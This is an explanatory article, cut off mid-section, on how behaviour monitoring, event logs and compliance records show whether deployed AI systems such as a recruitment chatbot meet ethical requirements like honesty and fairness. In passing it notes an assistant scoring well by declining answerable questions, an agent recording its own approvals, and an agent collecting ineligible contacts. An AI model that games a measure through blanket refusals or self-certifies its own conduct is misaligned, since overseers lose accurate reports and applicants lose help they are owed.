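# Behaviour monitoring results and compliance evidence as records of how deployed AI systems meet ethical requirements

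## What a record of ethical behaviour is

A record of ethical behaviour is information that an organisation keeps about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did in use, so that somebody can later compare the system's behaviour with what the organisation promised. Organisations use AI to screen job applicants, answer customers and carry out office tasks, and many promise that these systems will be fair, honest or open to human control. A record can be anything from a line in a log file to a letter of complaint.

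A firm that keeps no records cannot show that it behaved well, even if it did. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over several steps on its own, worked for a small licensed firm. In the runs without added controls, the firm had no record of the agent's queries. The agent had gathered 219 ineligible contacts and then dropped them, but only a transcript showed this, and nobody kept it. If a regulator had asked about the agent's last three months, the firm could have produced only the sent emails.

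### Systems, records and claims

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts an AI system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot on real applicants qualifies. The report calls any measurement after that point monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. Behaviour monitoring is the part of this in which people collect and analyse data on the system's outputs and actions, rather than on, say, the load on its servers. An Australian government technical standard, in its part headed *Monitor*, also counts intervention and incident response as monitoring. It is useful to distinguish measurement from these responses, because an organisation can measure diligently without changing anything.

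An AI system's provider and deployer usually hold the data. Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act's term "post-market monitoring system" covers only what providers do, although it is often the deployer who sees what happened to the people affected.

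In an invented example, a software company (the provider) sells a recruitment assistant that runs on a language model, and a retail chain (the deployer) uses it for shops in New York and several EU countries. In a typical month the chain receives 5,000 applications. The assistant scores each one from 0 to 100 and ranks the applications for each vacancy, and recruiters use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The assistant also answers applicants' questions about topics such as pay and shift patterns in a chat window, giving about 20,000 answers a month. The chain has promised that a recruiter will look at every application before a rejection goes out, that the chat will give no false information about a job, and that the ranking will treat groups of applicants fairly.

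ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the records-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines records as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in meeting legal obligations or doing business. A record may document one event or many. It is authoritative only if people can show that it is what it purports to be and that it came from the stated author at the stated time, and can trust it as a full and accurate account. The standard therefore advises making records at the time of the event or soon after, either by people with direct knowledge or by the systems that routinely do the work. For example, a log entry made in March is better evidence of what a recruiter reviewed that month than her recollection in June.

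A record becomes compliance evidence when somebody offers it to support a claim that a requirement was met. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a checkable claim has to specify the policy, the scope, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "Our assistant is fair" specifies none of these. A better claim would be: "In March, a recruiter opened every application that version 3.2 ranked below the cut-off before the chain sent a rejection, as the log of the applicant-tracking software shows." The claim includes the log's author because an AI agent often records its own approvals, and a log that the assistant wrote about itself would be weaker evidence than one from separate software.

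*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a log with a compliance label does not count as audit evidence. It requires one record per decision in a fixed format, with cryptographic protection that exposes tampering and enough structure for an auditor to reconstruct events from partial information. This is sensible for a claim about every rejection, since gaps in the log would defeat the claim. It is too narrow as a general definition, because an applicant's complaint has no fixed format and may be the only evidence of a harm that the logging software could not record.

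### Law, policy and value

ISO's *Compliance management systems* (2021) defines compliance as meeting all of an organisation's compliance obligations, which include both the requirements it must meet and those it chooses to meet. A company that calls itself compliant may therefore mean that it obeys the law, follows its own rules, or both. Compliance in either sense does not establish whether the company lives up to a value such as fairness.

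*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) separates the ethical question of how people *ought* to use a technology from the legal question of how they *shall* use it and the technical question of how they *can*. In its example, artists who value consent may think it wrong to collect copyrighted images from the web to train image generators, even where American fair-use law permits it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar separation and adds that an organisation may not use an ethical argument to get around legal procedures or take away legal rights. On that view, the law is a minimum, and an organisation that meets it must still examine who gains, who loses and who can obtain a remedy.

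New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary and given the required notices. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires audits to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

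The retail chain could publish an audit with an impact ratio of 0.7 for one racial group and meet its duty to publish, though other discrimination law would still apply. If the chain's own policy requires managers to investigate every ratio below 0.8 within a month, and nobody does, the chain has met this law but broken its policy. A chain whose tool selects every group at nearly the same rate, with no impact ratio below 0.98, still breaks the law if it never commissions the audit. A recruiter who opens each rejected application for two seconds satisfies a policy that "a person reviews every rejection" but does little to serve the value behind it, that somebody should consider the applicant's case.

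Low impact ratios are common in published audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These figures do not establish whether the employers broke the law. A note by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

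### Three questions

An event finding is a yes-or-no answer to whether a particular thing happened, such as whether a recruiter opened an application before the rejection went out. One trustworthy log entry can be enough to answer the question. A claim about every rejection in March is a series of event findings, and it cannot be established if the log has gaps, because nobody can say what happened in the missing cases.

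A rate finding records how often something happens, or to whom. The chain cannot have people read 20,000 chat answers a month, so it draws a random sample, in which every answer has the same chance of inclusion. Suppose reviewers read 400 answers and judge 12 of them, or 3%, false. Another 400 answers would probably have given a slightly different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Here a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives about 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 345 to 1,035 false answers in the month. Complaints could not replace the sample. One participant in NIST's workshops remarked that people tend to ignore automated feedback requests, or answer them only when they are unhappy.

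Every rate belongs to a model version, meaning a particular combination of model, instructions and settings. If the provider replaces version 3.2 with 3.3 on 15 March, a sample from the whole month mixes two systems, and a sample from February is only indirect evidence about April or May. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 New York audit reports with results for both 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they could not tell how to interpret a change in the ratios.

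A record cannot show by itself whether a system's behaviour was right. Whether a 3% rate of false answers is tolerable depends on what the errors concern, how they affect the applicants, and what the chain could have done instead. Pistilli and colleagues imagine a system that is perfectly transparent about collecting all of its users' personal data. It meets a goal of transparency, but nobody would call it moral for that reason. The count of errors also involves some judgement, because somebody had to decide what a "false" answer was before the reviewers could find 12 of them.

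The main kinds of record serve these questions unequally.

| Record | Who produces it | Example from the recruitment assistant | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log (automatic, time-ordered) | The provider's software, with settings the deployer chooses | Score, model version, and the time a recruiter opened the application | Did it happen? With complete logs, also how often |
| Graded sample of outputs | Human reviewers, or a grader (an AI model that labels outputs) | 400 chat answers with a label of true or false | How often? |
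| Outcomes by group | The deployer, from hiring decisions and applicants' demographic data | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race | To whom? |
| Complaints and incident reports | Applicants and staff; the deployer or provider for formal incidents | An applicant's account of a wrong answer about pay | Did it happen? A poor guide to how often |
| Audit report | An auditor independent of the activity under audit | Findings on whether the chain's logs support its claim | Either factual question, plus a verdict against stated criteria |

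The split between provider and deployer in the first row follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It makes developers of AI agents responsible for building logging that captures inputs, outputs, the tools an agent used and the plans it rejected. Deployers are responsible for adapting the logging to their own setting, protecting the logs and monitoring them for problems. The retail chain can therefore lack a record because the provider never built the means to capture it or because the chain never switched it on.

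### From one-off documents to monitoring

AI documentation started with texts that developers wrote once, usually at release. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes the main types. Model cards give a trained model's intended use, test results and known limits; data cards cover where training data came from and what it contains; system cards summarise risks and safeguards for a whole deployed system. These cards are descriptive, and none sets binding rules for a system in use or specifies the evidence that must accompany its decisions. Roboticists had meanwhile proposed an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which, unlike the cards, would have captured conduct as it occurred.

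*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) argued that model cards rely too heavily on a single snapshot of a system. The best-known example of a model card tested a smile detector on one public set of photographs. The paper accepted that this might be enough for a simple classifier, but argued that separate cards for each part of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which combined several models with safety filters and user feedback, would not explain how the whole system behaved. It preferred Reward Reports, in which designers state what they expect of a system, revisit its performance after release and log changes. The paper conceded that Reward Reports could not yet track performance on key measures over time.

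Documents that describe a system at one point in time still go out of date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that major changes to a model's capabilities, training or safety measures rarely lead to a matching update of its documents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls the resulting gap "code–document drift". It covers one remedy, DocML, a tool that prompts developers to record information in the programming environment where they already work. But the review found little guidance on how to combine logs, tests, monitoring and human review into a single record that is kept up to date. The older documents are still needed alongside continuous monitoring, because an auditor can use a version number in the chain's log only if some document describes that version.

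Ordinary software had moved toward constant checking much earlier, and developers were settling on automated quality control across a program's life by about 2008. To find out how far the monitoring of AI had come, Rao and colleagues started from 23 papers and a draft set of categories. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then held three workshops in April and May 2025, and the collection grew to 87 papers through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. (The report gives total attendance as over 250; the figures for the three sessions, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.) The result was six categories of monitoring:

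- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, regulations, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

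Compliance and operations were discussed less than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers. People who raised difficulties with compliance were mainly unsure *what* to monitor and less troubled by how, whereas for functionality they mostly wanted better methods for measuring targets they already had. These are counts of what invited experts and selected papers discussed, so they are weak evidence about what companies do.

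Ethical requirements do not fit neatly into NIST's compliance category. A false chat answer about pay would probably fall under functionality or human factors, and participants raised the question of whether some groups suffer more harm than others under the category of large-scale impacts. A team that monitored only compliance could miss both. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri) had already noted that work on AI ethics seldom discusses monitoring, outside technical papers on topics such as fairness and safety. The retail chain's managers would find plenty of tools for tracking a metric but much less help in choosing one to represent honesty.

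## Turning a value into something measurable

Before the retail chain can check whether the recruitment assistant is honest with applicants, it has to decide what counts as honesty. Philosophers and engineers have developed several procedures for turning a value into a number. The steps have different names, but in each procedure people make the value more specific in stages and record their choices so that others can dispute them.

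### Values, norms and requirements

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the values hierarchy, a tool he first proposed in 2013. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is morally desirable. Norms come next and express what respect for a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough for an engineer to build to. People can also work upwards from an existing requirement by asking why they are pursuing it. A company that already records how quickly its chat system replies could use this method to find out which value, if any, the measurement serves.

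The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, uses hen housing as an example. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that each hen should have enough living space, and one requirement is a floor area of at least 450 square centimetres per hen. An inspector can check that figure with a tape measure, but meeting it does not establish that the space is enough for a hen's welfare, since 450 square centimetres is less than a sheet of A4 paper. One person at the lecture asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, and van de Poel acknowledged that his approach does not cover this. The retail chain's managers could likewise specify in detail how an honest assistant behaves without discussing whether software should rank applicants.

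Van de Poel thought his hierarchy lacked a level, because people have to settle what a value means before they can derive norms from it. He calls this step conceptualisation, and describes three conceptions of privacy that would lead to different designs for a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, users need a way to decide who sees what, and to change their minds. If privacy means that information flows as people in that setting expect, a patient's data may reach her doctor but not her employer, and the designers would have to establish those expectations before they built anything.

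Honesty also has competing definitions. Under a narrow one, an honest speaker says nothing false. A broader one also rules out creating false beliefs with true statements, so a chat answer that a shop pays "up to $22 an hour" would be dishonest if every new starter gets $18. A still more demanding definition requires candour, such as telling applicants, even if they don't ask, that software ranks their applications. Many definitions of lying depend on the speaker's intention to deceive, but people dispute whether a language model has intentions, so the chain would do better to define honesty by what the assistant's answers convey.

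### Indicators and observable data

An auditor cannot tell from a requirement alone what to look at. The AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary team under the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, addresses this in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Its model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates a value. People can rarely observe this directly, so they choose indicators as signs of it. They then collect observables, the quantities or qualities that show how far each indicator holds.

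The group illustrates the model with a lake. People who drink from the lake and people who fish in it both care about water quality, but the drinkers want water that is fit to drink and the fishers want water that supports the food chain of the fish. Both can use the phosphate level as an indicator, but a low reading suits the drinkers better than the fishers, so even a perfectly accurate measurement cannot establish whether the water quality is good. The group therefore says that nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria. People have to argue for their choice at every level, which the group calls "indicator politics".

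Many of the observables in the group's worked examples are graded answers to questions about documents and procedures. Under transparency, one question is whether the organisation has documented the origin of its data, and the best answer is comprehensive logging with version control. A company could score well on such questions before its system had responded to any applicant. The group deliberately mixed process requirements with requirements on the system, but it warned that process requirements alone may invite "fig leaf behaviour" by companies with large compliance departments.

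Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), insert principles between values and criteria because, they argue, a value such as well-being describes a good state of affairs but not how to act. These principles serve much the same purpose as van de Poel's norms. The researchers developed their version for a robot that surveys radiological hazards and then tried it on a face-swapping program. They argue that even a good blueprint needs adapting to each system.

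IEEE 7000, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved in 2021, is an engineering standard for the same task. International standards bodies reissued it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Its central concept is the ethical value requirement. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) defines this as an organisational or technical requirement that serves values identified as relevant to the system by stakeholders and through further conceptual analysis. Both Spiekermann and Winkler worked on the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair of its working group. In their example, the value is privacy, one quality of it is informed consent, and the requirement is that users can consent easily, based on information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. They advise adding testable thresholds. "Laypeople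 can understand it" becomes testable only when the company decides, for instance, how many of 50 ordinary readers must answer questions about the text correctly.

The company enters each requirement in a Value Register, which uses numbered entries to link the value to the requirement, the threats to it, and the controls that address those threats. For the retail chain, one threat is that a shop raises its wage and nobody updates the vacancy record the chat draws on. A technical control could stop the chat from quoting any pay figure that a manager has not confirmed in the past month. An organisational requirement could oblige managers to enter a new wage on the day it takes effect. The register lets an auditor trace why a control exists. However, following IEEE 7000 is evidence of how a company designed its system, not of how the system behaves, and the standard includes a notice that complying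 with it does not amount to complying with the law.

Spiekermann and Winkler also warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. Students in Vienna analysed a system that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had first read a list of values picked privacy as the most important issue, while others who had skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop picked helpfulness, because customers would share location data in return for quick service. This is an anecdote, with no figures for how many students or customers took part, but it is still a reason for the chain to ask applicants what they want from the chat before it settles on honesty.

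### Honesty towards applicants, step by step

Suppose the chain has done this and applicants do care about honest answers. It could then make the following choices.

| Step | The chain's choice | What the choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Honesty towards applicants | Other things that matter to them, such as a quick reply |
| Conception | Telling applicants nothing false | True statements that mislead; silence about things they would want to know |
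| Norm | The chat gives no false information about a job | Job advertisements, and what recruiters say on the phone |
| Requirement | Statements on pay, shifts, location and contract length match the vacancy record in force at that moment, with a mismatch in at most 1% of answers a month | Errors in the vacancy record; topics outside it, such as promotion prospects; up to 200 wrong answers a month |
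| Indicator | The share of randomly sampled answers that reviewers mark as contradicting the record | How much each error matters to the applicant |
| Observable data | The text and time of each answer, the model version, the vacancy record as it then stood, and the reviewer's label | What the applicant understood, and what she did next |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If the vacancy software overwrites the old wage whenever a shop enters a new one, a reviewer in April cannot tell whether an answer from March was true when the applicant read it. The chain has to start keeping dated copies of the wages before it needs them for a review.

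An assistant could also score perfectly on this indicator by answering every question with "please ask the shop", because it would never contradict the vacancy record. The chain could add a second indicator, the share of questions that the assistant declined although the record contained the answer. This resembles the phosphate reading, since frequent refusals are good for accuracy but bad for candour. Somebody has to decide how many refusals are acceptable, because neither indicator determines that.

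Software teams often skip this work. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in a range of countries and found that teams handled fairness requirements inconsistently and often gave them lower priority than deadlines, model performance and missing features. They quote a requirement from earlier research that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers could not tell from this what to measure. Read literally, it might stop a lender from considering income, which Boufaied and colleagues count as a legitimate factor.

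A good specification can also go out of date. Van de Poel lists several ways values can change after designers have finished, including a change in the best conception of a value. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, made people feel watched even when it was not recording, a problem that designers overlooked if they thought of privacy only as control over information. If the chain later widens its conception of honesty to include misleading answers, its measured rate of dishonest answers will probably rise even if the assistant has not changed. The chain therefore needs to record the date and wording of each definition alongside the results.

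### What can be measured while a system runs

Kemell and colleagues sort the metrics for operating AI systems into seven categories. For the recruitment assistant, the metrics could include the share of applications with missing fields (data), the rate of false answers (model), hours of downtime (system and infrastructure), how often the provider releases a new version (process), cost per hire (business), applicants' satisfaction (user) and how long new staff stay (domain-specific). Ethics has no separate category because measures relevant to it appear across the others. Some need constant monitoring, while others need checking only when the provider trains or releases a new version.

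The three researchers then asked what each of the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI would mean for monitoring. An expert group set up by the European Commission published the guidelines in 2019.

| EU requirement | What people can measure during operation | What remains mainly a matter of design or process |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Alerts that call for a person to step in, for instance when fairness drifts | Assessing effects on fundamental rights before development; users' ability to make informed choices |
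| Technical robustness and safety | Errors, attacks, and conditions that should trigger a fallback | The fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Who accessed which data; data quality when new data arrive | Choice of training data; data-protection procedures |
| Transparency | Current accuracy figures, for updating what users are told | Documentation; explanations, which developers evaluate at release; notices that the user is dealing with AI |
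| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias in outputs; whether different groups can use the system; feedback | Accessible design; arrangements for participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use and other environmental effects | Effects on society and democracy, for which good metrics are hard to find |
| Accountability | Metrics that auditors can assess; some harmful effects | Records of trade-offs; procedures for redress |

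Fairness, accuracy and security are relatively easy to express as numbers. Much of transparency and accountability is documented in process records instead. These records can show that something happened, such as a rights assessment before launch, but they are poor evidence of how well it was done.

The boundary is less fixed than the mapping suggests. Kemell and colleagues treat notices to users mostly as a matter for the organisation, yet a log can record whether the notice appeared at the start of each chat. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test the mapping at a company. The EU list also has no separate requirement for honesty. The chain's indicator would fall under accuracy, within technical robustness, while openness about the use of AI would fall under transparency. A manager working through the list could easily assign these to different teams and never look at them together.

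Kemell and colleagues warn against reducing ethics to numbers. They argue that choosing metrics is itself an ethical decision, for example when a team must choose between conflicting fairness measures.

### Does the number deserve its name?

Reviewers judged only 3% of the 400 sampled chat answers false, so the chain might want to report that its assistant is "97% honest". The accuracy of that label depends on construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept, or construct, it is supposed to represent. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences into research on fairness in computing.

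*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) separates four things that people tend to confuse. The background concept is everything people mean by honesty. The systematised concept is the definition the chain picked for its purpose, agreement with the vacancy record. The measurement instrument consists of the sample, the reviewers and their instructions, and the measurement is the resulting 3%. Careful reviewers can make the instrument fit the systematised concept very closely, but that concept may still be a poor version of honesty.

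*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can fail to capture its construct. One is underrepresentation, where the measure covers only part of the concept. The chain's indicator does this by ignoring statements that are true but misleading. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the concept changes the score. If reviewers are more likely to pass a fluent, confident answer than a clumsy one, a new version with better prose will look more honest.

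Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components, each of which can be used to check the chain. Face validity is whether the measure looks plausible. The chain's indicator does, since false statements about pay plainly bear on honesty. Content validity is whether the measure covers all the relevant aspects of the concept. The indicator does worse here because it doesn't count misleading answers or silence.

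Several of the other tests need data. To test convergent validity, the chain would compare the indicator with another measure of the same thing. It could have staff pose as applicants and ask prepared questions, or ask new recruits after a month whether the job matched what the chat had told them. If version 3.3 looks more honest than 3.2 on one measure and less honest on another, at least one of the measures is tracking something other than honesty. To test discriminant validity, the chain would check what else the indicator might be tracking. If the rate of false answers is high only at shops that are slow to update their wages, the indicator is partly measuring how promptly managers update their records, and retraining the model would not help.

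Predictive validity requires the indicator to forecast something observable, such as how many new staff leave early because of the pay or hours. Hypothesis validity means the results should fit what people already have good reason to believe. For example, false answers should become more common just after a wage change, and an indicator that did not change then would be suspect. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure, including whether it still tracks honesty once the provider's bonus depends on it.

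The chain's measurement also needs to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that reliability is not enough, because a test can give the same score every time while leaving out much of its subject. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to grade text, describes validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. The chain's indicator may be good enough to compare two versions of the assistant on pay questions but too narrow to support an advertisement that calls it honest.

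Recent evidence suggests that mislabelled measures are a practical problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Among tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one.

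BBQ tests models for bias with questions about people from different social groups, and companies often report accuracy on it as their only bias result when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A provider that cites high BBQ accuracy may therefore be giving the retail chain evidence of its model's reasoning ability rather than its lack of bias.

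Weak correlations do not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that two tests may rest on different but legitimate conceptions of the same thing, much as two designers may disagree about privacy. They also found that benchmarks sometimes agreed because they shared a format, such as multiple choice. Convergent evidence in the chain should therefore come from different methods, since two indicators that rely on the same grader could agree simply because they share its mistakes.

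### When reviewers disagree

The validity of the chain's figure depends partly on the people who label the answers. Suppose the chain widens its check to misleading answers, and two reviewers read the same 400. Each flags 40 of them, or 10%, and they give the same label to 360, or 90%. This sounds like strong agreement, but two people who flagged 10% of answers at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag the same answer in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both would pass it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

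kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both reviewers flagged the same 20 answers, and each flagged another 20 that the other passed. This disagreement greatly affects the measured rate of misleading answers, which is 5% if the chain counts only answers that both reviewers flagged and 15% if one flag is enough.

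Kappa should be interpreted carefully because it depends on how common the flags are. If each reviewer had flagged half the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. The chain should therefore publish the four counts (both flagged, neither flagged, and each reviewer alone) along with kappa. Even a high kappa would not show that the labels were right, because two reviewers who consult the same outdated wage table will make the same mistakes.

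Some disagreement is plain error. If one reviewer misread $18 as $16, she will change her label when she looks again. Other disagreements survive a second look, and van de Poel's account of how stakeholders differ over values helps to sort them. Two reviewers may disagree about:

- whether the value is relevant, for instance whether honesty applies to a pleasantry such as "we're excited to hear from you"
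- how much it matters against other values, for instance when a precise answer about pay would reveal what one identifiable employee earns
- which conception is best, so that one objects only to falsehoods and the other also to misleading truths
- how to specify it, so that both object to misleading answers but only one thinks "up to $22 an hour" misleads

The chain can show both reviewers the vacancy record and each other's reasons, then let them revise their labels. It can also give a reviewer some of her earlier cases again without telling her. If she often contradicts herself, much of the disagreement is noise, and clearer instructions or more training may reduce it. If she is consistent and can defend her label, she probably holds a different view, and training her to label differently would raise kappa by hiding a moral dispute.

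In such a case the chain should keep both labels and the reasons for them, and have a named person decide which reading its policy follows. It still needs a single rule for its monthly figure, but it can also report the rate under the other reading. A recorded view can still be wrong. Van de Poel points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, which does not make discrimination morally valuable. He also warns that negotiated compromises can reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else's. Two employees of the chain may agree that "up to $22 an hour" is harmless when most applicants would call it a trick, so some reviewers should be people who have recently looked for a job.

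### Can anyone measure how ethical a system is?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark scores a system against correct answers. People can look at a photograph and check that it shows a cat, but they have no comparable way to check a moral answer. Philosophers disagree about which acts are right and, in metaethics, about whether moral facts exist and how anyone could know them.

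Some researchers have tried to get around this with moral dilemmas, such as whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Philosophers designed these dilemmas to probe intuitions and principles, not to test whether someone gives the correct answer. Researchers can poll the public and treat the majority's answer as correct, but they are then measuring how closely a system matches the opinions of the people polled, and the majority can be wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that researchers should talk about values instead of ethics, because they then have to say which values they mean and whose.

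The argument does not depend on moral relativism, because even if there are moral truths, a benchmark needs an agreed way of finding them. The argument's weak point is that some cases are hardly controversial. Almost everybody would condemn an assistant that lied about wages to lure people into bad jobs, and a test made of such cases could catch gross failures. But it would not yield a general score, because somebody would have to decide how many lies about wages are as bad as one leak of medical data.

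Defenders of compliance records can reply that such records don't need a general score. The chain claims only that the assistant's statements on four topics match the vacancy record in at least 99% of answers, and in each case there is a correct answer to check against. The AI Ethics Impact Group similarly presents its framework as a way to describe AI systems, leaving regulators and users to decide what is acceptable.

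This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means that the record does not show the system to be ethical, or even honest in the full sense. It also moves the moral decision from the test to the specification, and monitoring cannot show that the decision was right. A chain that wrote a weak requirement could meet it every month, and harms that nobody thought to specify would not appear in the figures. The group itself insists that every level involves a value judgement, so it is hard to regard the resulting description as neutral.

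In *A semi-automated software model to support AI ethics compliance assessment*, Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo (2024) found software that automatically checks building plans against fire codes and websites against accessibility standards, but they found only manual methods for checking AI ethics. They proposed only partial automation, because a person still has to judge what is ethically acceptable. Software can check compliance with fire codes more easily because people have already debated the required distances and materials and written them into law.

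A measure that captures only part of a value is still useful, especially when the results are bad. The AI Ethics Impact Group treats indicators as necessary conditions, so a system that fails one has not met the criterion, while a system that passes may still fall short elsewhere. If the assistant misstates pay in 10% of its answers, it falls short on nearly any conception of honesty, provided the vacancy record was right. If it misstates pay in 0.1%, the chain has ruled out one kind of dishonesty but learned nothing about the others. The chain should therefore publish the rate alongside the requirement, the conception of honesty behind it and the objections the chain overruled. An applicant who believed "up to $22 an hour" could then see that the chain had decided not to count her case.

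## Event logs and the findings they can support

The retail chain promises that a recruiter will look at every application before a rejection goes out. This promise allows no exceptions, so a sample cannot establish that the chain kept it. The chain needs a complete event log, and whether the log can show that the promise was kept depends on what its entries contain.

### What an entry should contain

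ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970 on AI logging, lists the usual components of a log entry: a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the event type, the content, and a severity label. Those might be enough to trace a software fault, but assessing a decision takes more. According to *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI*, somebody who did not watch an AI agent's run has to work out afterwards which steps the agent took and on what evidence, which safeguards were active, and where people exercised their own judgement.

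For one rejection, the recruitment assistant's log could contain the following.

| Field | Example | What people cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 09:21:07 | Whether the review came before the rejection |
| Model and configuration version | Version 3.2, cut-off 60 | Which system made the decision, and under which settings |
| Input and output, or references to them | Links to the stored CV and vacancy record; score 41 | Whether the score fits what the applicant sent |
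| Tool calls | Search of a licence register; result "no match" | Whether the error began in an outside database |
| Permissions | May send rejections for this vacancy until 31 March | Whether the assistant had authority to send the email |
| Human approvals and overrides | Recruiter 17 opened the application at 09:15 and approved the rejection at 09:19 | Who reviewed it, and whether anyone changed the outcome |
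| Policy in force | Review policy, edition of 1 February | Which rule applied that day |

If the log links to the CV, the chain does not have to copy personal data into the log. But it then has to keep the version of the CV that the assistant read, just as it has to keep dated copies of the wages.

Many logging systems store enough to replay a decision by running the same model on the same inputs to get the same output. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that this may not be enough to judge whether the decision was appropriate. In one example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that would have triggered a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators must work out whether the model scored it wrongly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment. Besides the score, they need the threshold, the rules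 that the software applied and the circumstances behind them.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide the recruitment process into five stages: extracting information from CVs and job descriptions, converting it into numbers, scoring, shortlisting, and a final decision by people. If the first stage misses a forklift licence because the applicant put it in a sidebar, the score may still be reasonable for the text that reached the model, and a log with only the final score would not show the mistake. Punzi and colleagues also describe gaps in what model suppliers tell the companies that build on their models. The assistant's provider may know the supplier's model only by its product name, and the supplier could change the model without changing the name, so the log's version field might not show the change.

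Recording all of this for every event costs money and can slow a system down, according to the ISO/IEC draft. Solozobov's scheme allows lightweight, sampled and full records. The chain could keep a full record of each rejection and a lightweight record of each chat answer, as long as the lightweight record includes the text and version that reviewers need.

### The ethical black box

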